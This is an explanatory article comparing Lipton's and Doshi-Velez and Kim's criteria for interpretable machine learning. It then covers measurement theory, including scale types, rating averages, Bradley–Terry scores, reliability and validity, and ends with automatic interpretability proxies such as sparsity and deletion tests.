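# Qualitative and quantitative criteria for interpretable machine learning, and why some criteria resist measurement

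## What Lipton and Doshi-Velez and Kim each proposed

Interpretable machine learning deals with models people can understand. Some researchers build models small enough for a person to read, while others write methods that explain the output of models too large to read. Judging whether either approach has succeeded requires criteria. A few criteria are easy to measure, such as the number of rules in a model. Trust and fairness are harder to measure, and any proposed measure of them is likely to be disputed.

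Much of that argument goes back to two short papers. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), Zachary Lipton classified what people mean by an interpretable model and their reasons for wanting one. In *A Roadmap for a Rigorous Science of Interpretability* (2017), Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim set out how researchers might test interpretability with experiments and formal proxies. People often associate Lipton with qualitative criteria and Doshi-Velez and Kim with quantitative ones, which roughly describes what each paper proposes but is misleading about what the three researchers believed.

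### How a supervised model gets its score

Lipton limits his paper to supervised learning, the kind of machine learning behind most automated decisions when he wrote. A developer collects many inputs paired with their correct outputs, such as patient scans labelled by whether the tumour was cancerous. A training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, which are its internal numbers, until the model's outputs closely match the labels. The trained model can then estimate the probability of cancer from a new scan. The developer adds a rule to turn predictions into decisions. In an example from the 2018 magazine version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, a spam filter discards any message that the model predicts to be spam with a confidence above some threshold.

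Before training, the developer sets some of the pairs aside at random. These are the test data, and the model's score on them stands for how well it will do on cases it has never met. The simplest such score is accuracy:

accuracy = (test cases where the prediction matches the label) ÷ (all test cases)

A filter that sorts 960 of 1,000 test messages correctly has an accuracy of 96%. The calculation uses only the predictions and the labels, so accuracy doesn't measure how the model arrived at a prediction or what happens afterwards to the person whose message or scan it classified.

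Lipton illustrates the gap with an imaginary set of pictures in which the only orange objects are basketballs. A model trained on them might label everything orange a basketball. It would still score well on test pictures from the same set, because every orange object in those is also a basketball.

People also have their own reasons for wanting more than a score. Someone denied a loan may want to strengthen their next application or contest a false premise in the decision. A patient may learn something about an illness from a doctor's explanation. In law, the reason for an act can change what the act is, as when intention distinguishes murder from manslaughter.

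### What Lipton thinks people are asking for

Lipton first made part of his case in *The Myth of Model Interpretability* (2015), a web essay on KDnuggets that disputed the popular claim that simple statistical models are interpretable and neural networks are black boxes. He presented the full paper at a workshop in New York in June 2016, revised it in 2017, and published the magazine version in *Communications of the ACM* in October 2018.

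Lipton's central argument is that a demand for interpretability points to a mismatch between a model's formal objective and the real costs of using it. The usual metrics need only predictions and correct labels, so someone who has computed the score and still asks for an interpretation must want something the score leaves out. If they could easily have written the missing thing as a mathematical function, they would have added it to the training objective and had no need to ask. His example is a hiring algorithm, which should serve productivity, ethics and legality, though nobody knows how to write a function that measures ethics.

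Lipton makes this claim in a stronger and a weaker form. In the 2016 text he writes that ethics and legality "don't admit direct optimization", which sounds like a matter of principle. Elsewhere he writes only that real objectives are difficult to encode, which leaves open the possibility that someone will manage it. His argument needs only the weaker claim. It explains why people ask for interpretations now, but it does not prove that any particular aim will always resist measurement.

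He then lists the aims, which he calls desiderata (things wanted):

- Trust has several meanings in use. It can be confidence in a model's accuracy, in which case a good test score already settles the matter, or a feeling of ease with the model, or a readiness to hand over control to it, which depends on whether the model fails in cases that people would get right.
- Causality matters because supervised models pick up associations, and researchers hope that reading a model will suggest causes they can then test, as with smoking and lung cancer.
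- Transferability is the capacity to go on working when conditions differ from those of the training data, including when use of the model itself changes the conditions.
- Informativeness is the help a model gives to a human decision-maker beyond its bare output, for example by pointing a doctor to similar past cases.
- Fair and ethical decision-making covers worries such as racial discrimination in predictions of whether a prisoner will reoffend, about which accuracy offers little assurance.

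The 2016 workshop text has only the first four. The later version adds a heading for fairness, although the 2016 text already included the hiring example.

Lipton cites a case from Rich Caruana and colleagues that shows how a model can score well but fail on transferability. A model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia gave a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. The pattern in the data was real, because doctors had treated asthma patients more aggressively and more of them survived. If a hospital used the model to decide whom to treat first, those patients would get less care and the pattern would no longer hold. The problem would not show up in test data, because the asthma patients in it had received the same aggressive treatment.

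### What counts as an interpretable model

Lipton then sorts the properties people propose for meeting these aims into two groups. Transparency concerns how a model works, and post-hoc explanation concerns what else one can learn from the model after training.

Lipton divides transparency into three forms. The strictest, simulatability, requires that a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every step of the calculation in reasonable time. "Reasonable" is vague, but Lipton thinks the vagueness has limits. Most people could work through a linear model (a weighted sum of the inputs) with 20 parameters, but few would claim to hold a thousand in mind at once. He also points out that a large model may need little work for one prediction. A full decision tree ten questions deep has 1,024 end points, but each prediction takes only ten answers. Whether a person can simulate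 such a tree depends on whether they must grasp all of it or only follow one path.

Decomposability requires each part of a model to have an intuitive meaning. For example, a branch of a decision tree might represent "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". A model fails this criterion when its inputs are obscure, and the apparent meaning of its parts can mislead even when the inputs are easy to understand. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy and weak immunity, so the weight alone doesn't show whether vaccination raises or lowers the risk.

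Algorithmic transparency is a property of the training procedure. For linear models, mathematicians can prove that training will converge to a unique solution, even on new data. Lipton wrote that no such guarantee existed for deep neural networks, which pass inputs through many layers of parameters.

A post-hoc explanation doesn't have to show how the model works inside. It may be a sentence of text, a list of similar cases, or a saliency map, an image that highlights the pixels that would most affect the output if changed. Lipton notes that people are interpretable only in this sense, because they can give reasons for what they do but nobody can step through the workings of their brains.

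This division makes it hard to rank models by interpretability in general. Linear models have the advantage in algorithmic transparency, but they often need heavily processed inputs to match a neural network's accuracy, and then they lose decomposability. With enough inputs, they lose simulatability as well. In a later symposium paper, *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!* (2017), Lipton asked whether a linear model is interpretable and gave three answers, depending on what the word means. The model is interpretable if the word means simple, may be with post-hoc help if it means able to give verbal reasons, and is not if it means able to explain what in the world its predictions depend on. A single interpretability score would have to combine these answers, and Lipton gives no reason to think they can be measured in the same unit.

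### Doshi-Velez and Kim on incompleteness

Doshi-Velez and Kim define interpretability as "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a ...". They take the core of this definition from a dictionary and concede that a formal definition of explanation remains elusive. They focus on the purpose of interpretability.

Doshi-Velez and Kim write that people want machine learning systems to be safe and non-discriminatory as well as accurate, but that these further criteria often "cannot be completely quantified". For example, an engineer cannot list every test that a semi-autonomous car would have to pass, and a lender cannot list every hidden factor that might make a credit score discriminatory. In such cases interpretability serves as a fallback, because if the system can explain its reasoning, a person can check whether that reasoning is sound.

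Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that many systems, such as machines that sort mail by postal code, need no explanation. Either mistakes have minor consequences, or long use has shown that the system works, as with collision avoidance in aircraft. They trace the need for explanation to "incompleteness in the problem formalization", meaning a gap between the written objective and what people want.

Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish incompleteness from uncertainty. A tracking system's estimate of a missile's position may be uncertain, but engineers can quantify that uncertainty and reason with it. Incompleteness leaves an error that nobody has quantified. Another of their examples is a clinical system that chooses treatments to control cholesterol. The system could attach a margin of error to its forecast of a patient's cholesterol level, but if its designers never considered whether patients would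 keep taking the treatment, the margin would not account for that omission. More cholesterol data would narrow the margin without correcting the omission.

The cholesterol system illustrates what Doshi-Velez and Kim call mismatched objectives, where an algorithm optimizes a stand-in for the real goal. They describe four other scenarios. In scientific understanding, the goal is knowledge, and nobody can fully state what knowledge is. In safety, the possible failures are too many to list or test. In ethics, a notion of fairness may be too abstract to encode, or people may discover a bias they hadn't thought to guard against. Multi-objective trade-offs arise when two aims conflict, such as privacy and the quality of predictions.

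Trade-offs fit the pattern least well. Doshi-Velez and Kim allow that both aims may be fully specified, so that each can be measured. But people don't know how much of one aim they give up for the other, and they may have to decide case by case. They can therefore need to use judgement about a criterion even after it has been measured.

### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim then describe two ways researchers had been testing interpretability. Some showed that a system was useful in an application and inferred that it must be interpretable. Others declared a class of models interpretable, such as sparse linear models, which use only a few inputs, and then looked for the most accurate model in that class. Doshi-Velez and Kim write that both approaches rest on some notion of "you'll know it when you see it". They do not dismiss this notion, since people are the right judges of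 what people understand, but it provides no way to compare a model that uses few inputs with one that uses few prototypes (typical examples).

Doshi-Velez compared the demand for interpretability with a demand for "good predictions" in the abstract of *Why Interpretability*, a workshop talk that presented joint work with Kim. Both demands are reasonable but too vague to test. Researchers replaced the demand for good predictions with specific quantities, such as average performance on test data. She proposed doing the same for interpretability, with a separate evaluation for each concrete need.

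The 2017 paper sorts the possible evaluations into three levels:

- Application-grounded evaluation has the intended users do the real task, for example doctors making diagnoses, and measures how well they do it with the explanations.
- Human-grounded evaluation has people, often without special training, do a simplified task that keeps the essence of the real one, such as predicting a model's output from an input and an explanation.
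- Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no human subjects and scores explanations by a formal proxy, a quantity such as sparsity that stands in for explanation quality.

An experiment with doctors costs a great deal and tests the thing that matters. A proxy costs little, and a good result on it means something only if earlier work has tied the proxy to human understanding. Doshi-Velez and Kim therefore want the levels to inform one another, and they suggest a way to connect them. Imagine a table with a row for each real task and a column for each method of explanation. Each cell records how well the method served the task: how far, say, a decision tree less than four questions deep helped doctors to identify pneumonia in patients under 30. Matrix factorization, a technique also used to recommend films, would then look for a short list of numbers *u* for each task and *v* for each method,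 such that

performance of method *j* on task *i* ≈ *uᵢ* · *vⱼ*

where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. If a few entries per list reproduce the table well, they mark the factors on which interpretability depends, and they predict how a method will do on a task where nobody has tried it.

Doshi-Velez and Kim guess at what the factors might be. The task factors are the user's available time and expertise, where the problem is incomplete and how badly, and whether the user wants the reason for one decision or the general pattern. The method factors include the kind and number of "cognitive chunks", the basic units of an explanation.

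Doshi-Velez and Kim report no experiments, and they admit that every cell of their table would need its own expensive study. *On the Semantic Interpretability of Artificial Intelligence Models* (2019) fairly describes their proposal as a taxonomy rather than a method. Doshi-Velez and Kim later studied how people understand explanations, in work with Menaka Narayanan and others that *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020) cites.

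### How far apart the two papers are

Lipton's proposal is usually described as qualitative and Doshi-Velez and Kim's as quantitative, which is accurate for the results they produce. Lipton offers no scale or protocol, while a researcher who follows Doshi-Velez and Kim ends up with a figure, such as the share of cases in which people correctly predicted the model's output.

This contrast overstates how much Lipton's views differ from Doshi-Velez and Kim's. All three hold that some aims cannot be fully quantified, and Kim and Doshi-Velez open their 2017 conference tutorial, *Interpretable Machine Learning*, with the same example Lipton uses, the pneumonia model and its asthma patients. *Quantifying Interpretability and Trust in Machine Learning Systems* (2019) cites both papers for the same point, the lack of quantitative standards for evaluation.

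Lipton does not oppose measurement. He writes that a claim of transparency can be shown directly, and that anyone who offers a post-hoc explanation should set an objective and give evidence that the explanation meets it. He puts richer training objectives and performance metrics first among directions for future work. His examples are penalties that push a model to use fewer inputs, and training that weights some errors more heavily than others. In the magazine version, he complains that explanations in text and pictures still lack a "rigorous standard of correctness", and that researchers sometimes avoid the issue by asking people what they prefer.

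That complaint applies to one of Doshi-Velez and Kim's own suggestions, a human-grounded experiment in which people see two explanations and choose the better one. This measures how often people prefer an explanation, but not whether it is true of the model. Their prediction task is less vulnerable to the complaint because people's predictions can be checked against the model's actual output.

Doshi-Velez and Kim leave more to judgement than their reputation suggests. They write that interpretability can help in "qualitatively ascertaining" whether a system is fair, safe to rely on or worthy of trust. The abstract of the paper's later version, *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, also uses the word "qualitatively". They propose scoring an explanation by how well it serves a task or satisfies a proxy, but they leave a person to read the explanation and decide whether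 the system is fair.

Doshi-Velez and Kim are more optimistic than Lipton about formalizing fairness. They observe that researchers on fairness and privacy had formalized their criteria, and that rigorous work followed without any need for interpretability, though they still list ethics among the incomplete problems. Lipton writes that even reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, needs a single number to maximize, and that people struggle to put into words what success would be for fairness.

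Lipton disagrees more sharply with Doshi-Velez and Kim about what to do next. He wants researchers to separate the meanings of interpretability before anyone measures it. He argues that if researchers have posed the wrong problem, neither algorithms nor experiments will fix it. Doshi-Velez and Kim expect usable definitions to come from the measurements, and they intend their table of tasks and methods to serve that purpose.

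In his symposium paper, Lipton illustrates his concern through a hypothetical case in which people object to automated lending because they want the decision-maker to understand what a loan is. No explanation of a supervised model could satisfy them, because the model has no such understanding. Researchers could still measure how quickly loan officers read the explanations and report an improvement.

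Application-grounded evaluation answers part of this worry because it requires only a task that somebody wants done, with no agreed definition of interpretability. If doctors make fewer wrong diagnoses, the result has value. This approach works less well when people disagree about what counts as success. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest testing whether an explanation leads to less discrimination, but a researcher must first decide which decisions count as discriminatory, and so must quantify the criterion that was too abstract to encode.

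## How a quality is turned into a number

Before researchers can measure a quality, they have to define it, as when they decide which decisions count as discriminatory. Social scientists have long had to do this, because nobody can observe intelligence or social class directly. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought their vocabulary to machine learning. A quality that nobody can observe directly is called a construct. To measure it, a researcher chooses something observable to stand for it, and this choice is called the operationalization. The researcher then assigns numbers to the observations and tests whether the numbers behave as measurements of the construct should.

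### Choosing something to observe

Simulatability, as Lipton uses the term, is a person's ability to work through a model's whole calculation in reasonable time. It looks easy to measure, because a researcher could record the share of outputs people predict correctly, the time they take, or the number of steps in the calculation.

Prediction accuracy, response time and step counts are all imperfect measures of how easily people can follow a model. If a model approves 90% of loan applications, someone who always answers "approve" will predict 90% of its outputs correctly without doing any of the calculation. A short response time may mean that the model is easy to follow or that the person gave up and guessed. Counting steps doesn't involve testing people, so the count shows how hard a model is for people to follow only if more steps make it harder.

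In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019), participants took longer to work through decision trees, neural networks and logistic regressions (weighted sums converted into probabilities) as the number of operations rose. Some spent more than 30 minutes on a neural network. The paper suggests that they kept going because they feared losing their pay, so people at work would probably have stopped sooner.

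Somebody also has to decide how long is reasonable. Lipton thinks the limits of human cognition confine the ambiguity to "several orders of magnitude", but three orders of magnitude separate two seconds from about half an hour. The limit rules out a model with millions of parameters, but a researcher comparing two small models has to choose a cut-off and defend it.

Later researchers often use "simulatability" to mean something different. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) quotes a definition from a programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which simulatability is a user's ability to predict a model's behaviour from its explanation. A person could do that without knowing any of the model's arithmetic. Researchers test this ability in two ways. In forward simulation, the task Doshi-Velez and Kim suggested, a person predicts the model's output from an input and an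 explanation. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input, its output and the explanation, then predicts what the model will do when the input changes.

A prediction score also needs a baseline. If people correctly predict 80% of outputs with an explanation and 78% without it, the explanation has contributed little. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses two phases to test whether predictions improve after people see the explanations.

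Two studies can thus both report "simulatability" but measure different things. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) endorses a remedy from Wallach and others of defining the concept systematically before designing the instrument, then checking the instrument against that definition.

### Four kinds of scale

Numbers can carry different amounts of information, and some kinds of arithmetic make sense only for some of them. The usual account of these differences comes from *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946). The psychologist S. S. Stevens wrote it after a British Association committee had spent seven years debating whether human sensation could be measured and failed to agree on what measurement meant. He proposed that measurement is any assignment of numerals according to rules, and that different rules produce different scales. He classified the scales according to which changes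 to the numbers preserve the information they record.

| Scale | What the numbers record | Changes that lose nothing | Arithmetic it permits | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Same or different | Swapping any label for another unused one | Counting cases, finding the commonest category | The output a person predicted, "approve" or "refuse" |
| Ordinal | Order | Any change that keeps the order | Median, percentiles | A rating of clarity from 1 to 5 |
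| Interval | Order and equal differences | Multiplying by a positive constant, adding a constant | Mean, standard deviation | The clock time at which a person finished |
| Ratio | All of these and equal ratios | Multiplying by a positive constant | All of these, and statements such as "twice as much" | The minutes a person took |

Each scale also permits the arithmetic of the scales above it in the table. A ratio scale adds meaningful ratios, so twenty minutes is twice ten minutes in any unit of time. On an interval scale such as Celsius, 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, because the ratio changes with the unit. The same temperatures are 68 and 50 degrees Fahrenheit.

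Statisticians have disagreed about whether a scale's type should decide which calculations a researcher may do. *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* (Velleman and Wilkinson, 1993) retells Frederic Lord's story about a professor who sells football shirts. First-year students accuse him of selling them unusually low numbers. He protests that the numbers are only labels, but a statistician tests the accusation by averaging them. Whether a calculation makes sense therefore depends on the question as well as the scale.

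Velleman and Wilkinson also point out that percentages fit none of the four types well, because they have a limit at both ends. The share of outputs that people predict correctly, perhaps the most obvious score for simulatability, is a percentage.

The scale of the observation may also differ from the scale of the construct. A model that takes 20 minutes to simulate takes twice as long as one that takes ten, but it isn't necessarily half as simulatable. *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (Syiem and Velloso, 2026) makes a similar point about tests of understanding, where one extra mark represents the same gain everywhere on the test only if every question is equally hard for every student.

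### Why averaging ratings assumes too much

Researchers often ask people to rate an explanation from 1 to 5 and then average the ratings. Suppose three people rate two explanations for clarity. Explanation A gets 3, 3 and 3, and explanation B gets 1, 2 and 5. A averages 3 and B averages 2.67, so A appears clearer.

But ratings record only an order. Syiem and Velloso note that the five levels could just as well be labeled 1, 2, 7, 16 and 41, with no loss of information. With those labels, A averages 7 and B averages 14.67, so B now appears clearer, although the raters' answers are the same. A's median is higher than B's under both sets of labels. Averaging the original ratings assumes that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 5, and nothing in the ratings shows that it is.

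Even with equal steps between ratings, averages can put two systems in the wrong order, because a rating rounds off what the person thinks, as Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022) proved in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*. Suppose a rater privately judges quality on a continuous scale from 0 to 5 and rounds up to give a rating. The rater judges one method's two explanations at 1.9 each, and another method's at 1.1 and 2.1. The first method has the higher true average, 1.9 against 1.6, but it gets ratings of 2 and 2, while the second gets 2 and 3. Such a reversal can happen only if the true averages are less than a point apart. Gaps that small are common, since a new system is often only slightly better than the last.

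Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also studied the problem using stories written by people and by language models of different sizes. Based on earlier work, they expected raters to show five preferences, such as a preference for each larger model over the next smaller one. Averages of five-point ratings showed only two of the five. All five appeared when raters instead estimated how likely they were to prefer one system over another. This is a single experiment, and its conclusion depends on the expected preferences being correct.

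Stevens wrote that, strictly, nobody should average ordinal data, but he allowed a "pragmatic sanction" for doing so because it often leads to useful results. The averages are wrong only to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal. Some researchers still defend averaging ratings across several related questions, but Syiem and Velloso report wide agreement that ratings from a single question shouldn't be averaged.

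Averaging ratings remains common. Syiem and Velloso examined 94 papers from a 2024 conference on human-computer interaction. About half of the 257 tests for differences among several groups or factors involved averaging the ratings at some stage. They recommend cumulative link models, a form of regression that uses the order of the ratings without assuming equal steps between them. A researcher who reports averages should put little weight on small differences between those averages.

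### Turning choices into a scale

Researchers can avoid ratings by showing people two explanations and asking which they prefer. A single choice reveals very little, and *Beyond correlation* (2024) classes such preferences as nominal data. With enough choices, however, a statistical model can estimate a score for each explanation. One such model is the Bradley–Terry model, named after the statisticians who published it in 1952. It gives every explanation a positive number for its strength. If A has strength *a* and B has strength *b*, then

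P(A over B) = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

The odds that a person chooses A are *a* to *b*. Doubling every strength changes none of these probabilities, so the strengths form a ratio scale. The choices alone aren't enough to establish this scale. It also depends on the assumption that the formula is correct, which the researcher has to check.

Suppose people choose A over B 75% of the time, which gives odds of 3 to 1, and choose B over C 75% of the time as well. If C has a strength of 1, B must have 3 and A must have 9. The odds of A against C are then 9 to 1:

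P(A over C) = 9 / (9 + 1) = 90%

The comparison between A and C makes the model testable, because the other two comparisons predict its result and that prediction can be wrong. With only two explanations, some pair of strengths would fit any percentage other than 0% or 100%.

Suppose people choose A over C only 60% of the time. A computer can still fit the model by finding the strengths that make the observed choices most probable. If people compared each pair equally often, these strengths are about 2.7 for A, 1.6 for B and 1 for C. They predict 62% for A over B, 62% for B over C and 73% for A over C, each about 13 percentage points from what people chose. Chance could produce gaps this large if people compared each pair only a handful of times, but not if they did so several hundred times. The strengths still rank A first and C last, so a reader who saw only the strengths would have no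 reason to suspect the poor fit.

The problem is worse if a stable majority prefers C to A. Then most people prefer A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A. This violates transitivity, the rule that preferring A to B and B to C means preferring A to C. Any ranking of the three explanations will contradict at least one of these majorities, and collecting more choices will not help.

Majority preferences can form a cycle even when each person's ranking is consistent. Suppose there are three groups of equal size, and the first ranks three explanations A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two-thirds of people then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. One group might care most about brevity and another about detail, in which case separate scores for each property would be more informative than a combined index.

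Even when the model fits well, the strengths reflect how consistently people choose an explanation, which may differ from how much better they think it is. If everyone finds A very slightly better than B, A wins every time, and its estimated strength relative to B is infinite. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky add that a system can win more than half of such comparisons and still be the worse choice if it occasionally fails catastrophically.

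### Whether repeated measurements agree

Once researchers have numbers, they can test their reliability, which is how closely repeated measurements of the same thing agree. Jacobs and Wallach describe a statistical model that scored the effectiveness of Tim Clifford, a New York teacher, using changes in his pupils' test results. He received 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Clifford had taught for more than 26 years, and his teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much.

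A researcher could test the reliability of a simulatability score by asking people to work through the same model again a few weeks later. If they are faster the second time, the measure may be unreliable, or they may have learned how the model works. Jacobs and Wallach allow for this kind of real change. An adult's measured height, for example, can fall over the decades because people get shorter as they age.

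Averaging many measurements reduces random errors, because the high ones and the low ones tend to cancel out, but it does not remove errors that lean in one direction. Jacobs and Wallach cite research on dating websites, where both men and women overstate their height but men do so more often and by more. Averaging thousands of profiles would still give the wrong height for both, and it would exaggerate the difference between them. Similarly, if a simulatability study recruits only programmers, adding more programmers will not show how loan officers would do.

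Agreement between raters can mislead for the same reason. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, discusses tests in which a language model plays a user. If the simulated user behaves unlike real users, raters can agree perfectly about how well an AI system served it, but their ratings won't show how well the system serves real users.

Researchers benefit from knowing whether a measure is unreliable or measures the wrong thing. If it is unreliable, they may have understood the construct correctly and need only a better proxy for it, as *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (2022) explains.

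### Whether the numbers measure the right thing

Validity is how far a score reflects the construct. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) credits the idea of construct validity to a 1955 paper by the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) uses the idea to assess benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions for AI models, and *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies Jacobs and Wallach's version to language models that grade other models' output. Jacobs and Wallach stress that validity is a matter of degree. A researcher builds a case for it from several kinds of evidence.

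A measure has content validity if it covers everything relevant to the construct. A simulatability test that counts correct predictions but sets no time limit leaves out part of Lipton's definition. Such omissions can be serious. Caban cites an evaluation of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks for a user) in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of the airline booking tasks.

For criterion validity, researchers compare the score with some outside standard. Ryan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AutoMetrics*, built automatic scores for outputs such as travel plans and compared them with human feedback. They used Kendall's tau, which considers every pair of outputs and checks whether the two measures put the pair in the same order. Leaving ties aside,

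tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ (all pairs)

A tau of 1 means the orders match completely, and 0 means they match no more often than they conflict. With one of the two language models they tried, their scores beat every alternative on all five tasks, but tau still ranged only from about 0.15 to 0.38. Even at 0.38, the automatic score and the human feedback agreed on only about 69% of pairs. Human ratings are also an imperfect standard, for the reasons given above. For simulatability, a better criterion might be whether people who predict a model well in a study also notice its mistakes when they use it at work.

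Convergent validity requires that different measures of the same construct agree. Simulation time and the number of operations rise together, which is some evidence that both reflect simulatability. But two measures with the same flaw will also agree. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of COMPAS, a tool used in American courts to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Its developer counts a new arrest within two years as reoffending. COMPAS scores would probably correlate with those of other tools that rely on arrests, but the correlation would not correct for false arrests or for crimes that never led to an arrest.

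Discriminant validity requires that a score not follow another construct more closely than it should. Jacobs and Wallach describe health systems that used predicted costs to identify the patients with the greatest medical needs. Only 18% of the patients one model selected for extra care were Black, although racial disparities in health would suggest a higher figure. Black patients had cost less than white patients with similar needs because they had less access to care, so predicted costs partly measured access.

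To look for similar problems across AI evaluation, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 language models on 56 benchmarks. They excluded eight benchmarks with unusable rankings and checked which of the rest ranked the models similarly. Accuracy on BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, correlated more strongly with benchmarks of reasoning than with other benchmarks of bias. In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The passage doesn't include that information, so the right answer is "not answerable". A model might answer "John" because it has absorbed a stereotype or because it reasons poorly, and the accuracy score is the same in both cases.

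Whether two safety benchmarks scored answers in the same format, such as multiple choice, predicted their correlation better than whether they tested the same concept. Desai and colleagues caution that weak correlations don't prove the benchmarks are bad, since a concept such as bias may have several parts that vary independently. They also did not adjust for general ability, which may raise a model's results on many benchmarks.

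Simulatability scores, like BBQ scores, can reflect something other than the quality they are meant to measure. A doctor may predict the output of an accurate diagnostic model by making the diagnosis herself, in which case the study measures her medical knowledge rather than her understanding of the model. Comparing predictions made with and without the explanation helps separate what the explanation contributes from what the doctor already knew.

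Some researchers now make that comparison without people. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), one model learns to predict another model's outputs with the help of explanations, and a copy learns to do so without them. The difference in their success serves as an estimate of how useful the explanations would be to a person. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* warns that language models used in this way can bypass the explanation. A model that can work out the answer from the input alone may predict 95% of the outputs correctly whether the explanation is accurate, misleading or blank.

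## Scores computed without human subjects

Using one language model to test another model's explanations saves the cost of recruiting people. Most of the scores that Doshi-Velez and Kim would call functionally-grounded are much simpler, and some only count the parts of a model. A computer can calculate them in seconds, so researchers can compare thousands of explanations, or add the score to the training objective so that the model is trained to score well.

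### Size and sparsity

The simplest scores measure the size of a trained model, on the assumption that people find smaller models easier to follow. For a linear model, researchers count the nonzero weights, since an input with a weight of zero has no effect on the output. For a decision tree, they count the nodes, which are the tree's questions and end points.

Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, used proxies of this kind when they compared 16 methods on 216 real-world datasets. The comparison took more than 700,000 training runs, far too many for a study with human subjects. They ranked the methods by predictive performance rather than interpretability, because they saw no consistent and objective way to compare a tree's size with a linear model's sparsity. They also labelled each method with one of Lipton's three forms of transparency, such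 as simulatable for decision trees and decomposable for linear models. The label applies to the method, so a decision tree counts as simulatable whether it has seven nodes or a thousand.

Oude Hoekstra and den Hengst (2025) point out in *Symbolic Quantile Regression for the Interpretable Prediction of Conditional Quantiles* that each class of model has its own definition of sparsity. In *Learning Optimal Fair Classification Trees* (2022), Jo and colleagues proposed a common unit called "decision complexity", the smallest number of parameters a classifier needs to make a prediction about a new case. They used it to compare trees with other classes of model on interpretability, fairness and accuracy together, and found that restricting a model to a shallow tree often worsened results only slightly.

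That one-line definition doesn't specify whether to count all 2,047 questions and end points in Lipton's tree, which is ten questions deep, or only the 11 on the path to a single prediction. The tree is about a hundred times as complex as a linear model with 20 weights under the first count, and about half as complex under the second.

Doshi-Velez and Kim ask how to compare a model that is sparse in features with one that is sparse in prototypes, and a common unit does not answer that question either. Suppose a lender has 30 facts about each applicant. Model A multiplies five of the facts by weights and adds up the results. Model B stores three typical past applicants, finds the one most like the new applicant, and predicts the outcome that past applicant had.

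| What the researcher counts | Model A | Model B | Sparser model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items to read | 5 weights | 3 past applicants | B |
| Stored numbers | 5 weights and a constant, 6 in all | 3 × 30 facts and 3 outcomes, 93 in all | A |
| Facts needed about a new applicant | 5 | 30 | A |

All three counts are correct, and they differ because nobody has established how much effort it takes to understand a prototype. An experienced loan officer might recognize a past applicant as a familiar type, which would make the prototype a single "cognitive chunk" in Doshi-Velez and Kim's sense, while a newcomer might have to check all 30 facts. The gap is wider for images. Three prototype images of 28 by 28 pixels contain 2,352 numbers, yet a person can take in each image at a glance.

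To find an exchange rate between prototypes and weights, a researcher would have to give people a task and measure how many prototypes help them as much as five weights do. The rate would probably change with the task. For example, a refused loan applicant can see from the weights which facts to improve, while prototypes may help a loan officer notice that an applicant resembles nobody the lender has dealt with before.

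Some scores give different parts of a model different costs. Oude Hoekstra and den Hengst work on symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data. They give each symbol in the formula a number of points and add them up:

- 1 point for an input, a constant, or a plus, minus or multiplication sign
- 2 points for a division or a square
- 3 points for a sine or cosine
- 4 points for an exponential, a logarithm or a square root

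The square root of one input therefore scores 5, the same as the sum of three inputs. It also scores higher than the sine of that input, though many people would find a square root easier. Oude Hoekstra and den Hengst took this scoring method from earlier work on symbolic regression. It affects which models they get, because their search keeps the most accurate formula it finds at each total score, and the user chooses among those. Each input adds one point whether it is a person's age or an obscure ratio, so the total leaves out what Lipton calls decomposability.

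### Deleting and preserving inputs

Many explanations rank a model's inputs by importance, as a saliency map does with pixels. A deletion test checks the ranking by removing the top-ranked inputs and seeing how far the output falls. Let *f*(*x*) be the model's output for an input *x*, and let *x*₋ₖ be the same input without its *k* top-ranked parts. Then

drop(*k*) = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*₋ₖ)

Researchers usually average the drop over several values of *k*. Suppose a model gives an applicant a 90% chance of repaying a loan. One explanation ranks income first and debts second. The output falls to 60% without income and to 30% without either, so the drops are 30 and 60 points, and the average is 45. A rival explanation ranks postcode first and income second. The output falls to 85% without postcode and to 55% without either, so the average drop is 20 points and the first explanation does better.

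A preservation test instead keeps only the top-ranked inputs and removes the rest. If the ranking is good, the output should barely change.

These tests are meant to measure faithfulness, which people cannot judge by looking at an explanation. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) reviews the reasons. If an explanation looks wrong, the explanation method may be at fault, or the model may have learned something wrong that the explanation shows correctly. The deletion test does not depend on what anyone expects an explanation to look like.

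Its main weakness is that most models cannot accept an input with a part missing, so the researcher has to put something in the gap. Replacing an applicant's income with zero describes a person who earns nothing, not one whose income is unknown. Replacing it with the average may produce a combination that no real applicant has, such as an average income and very large debts. In a photograph, researchers usually fill the gap with grey or blur.

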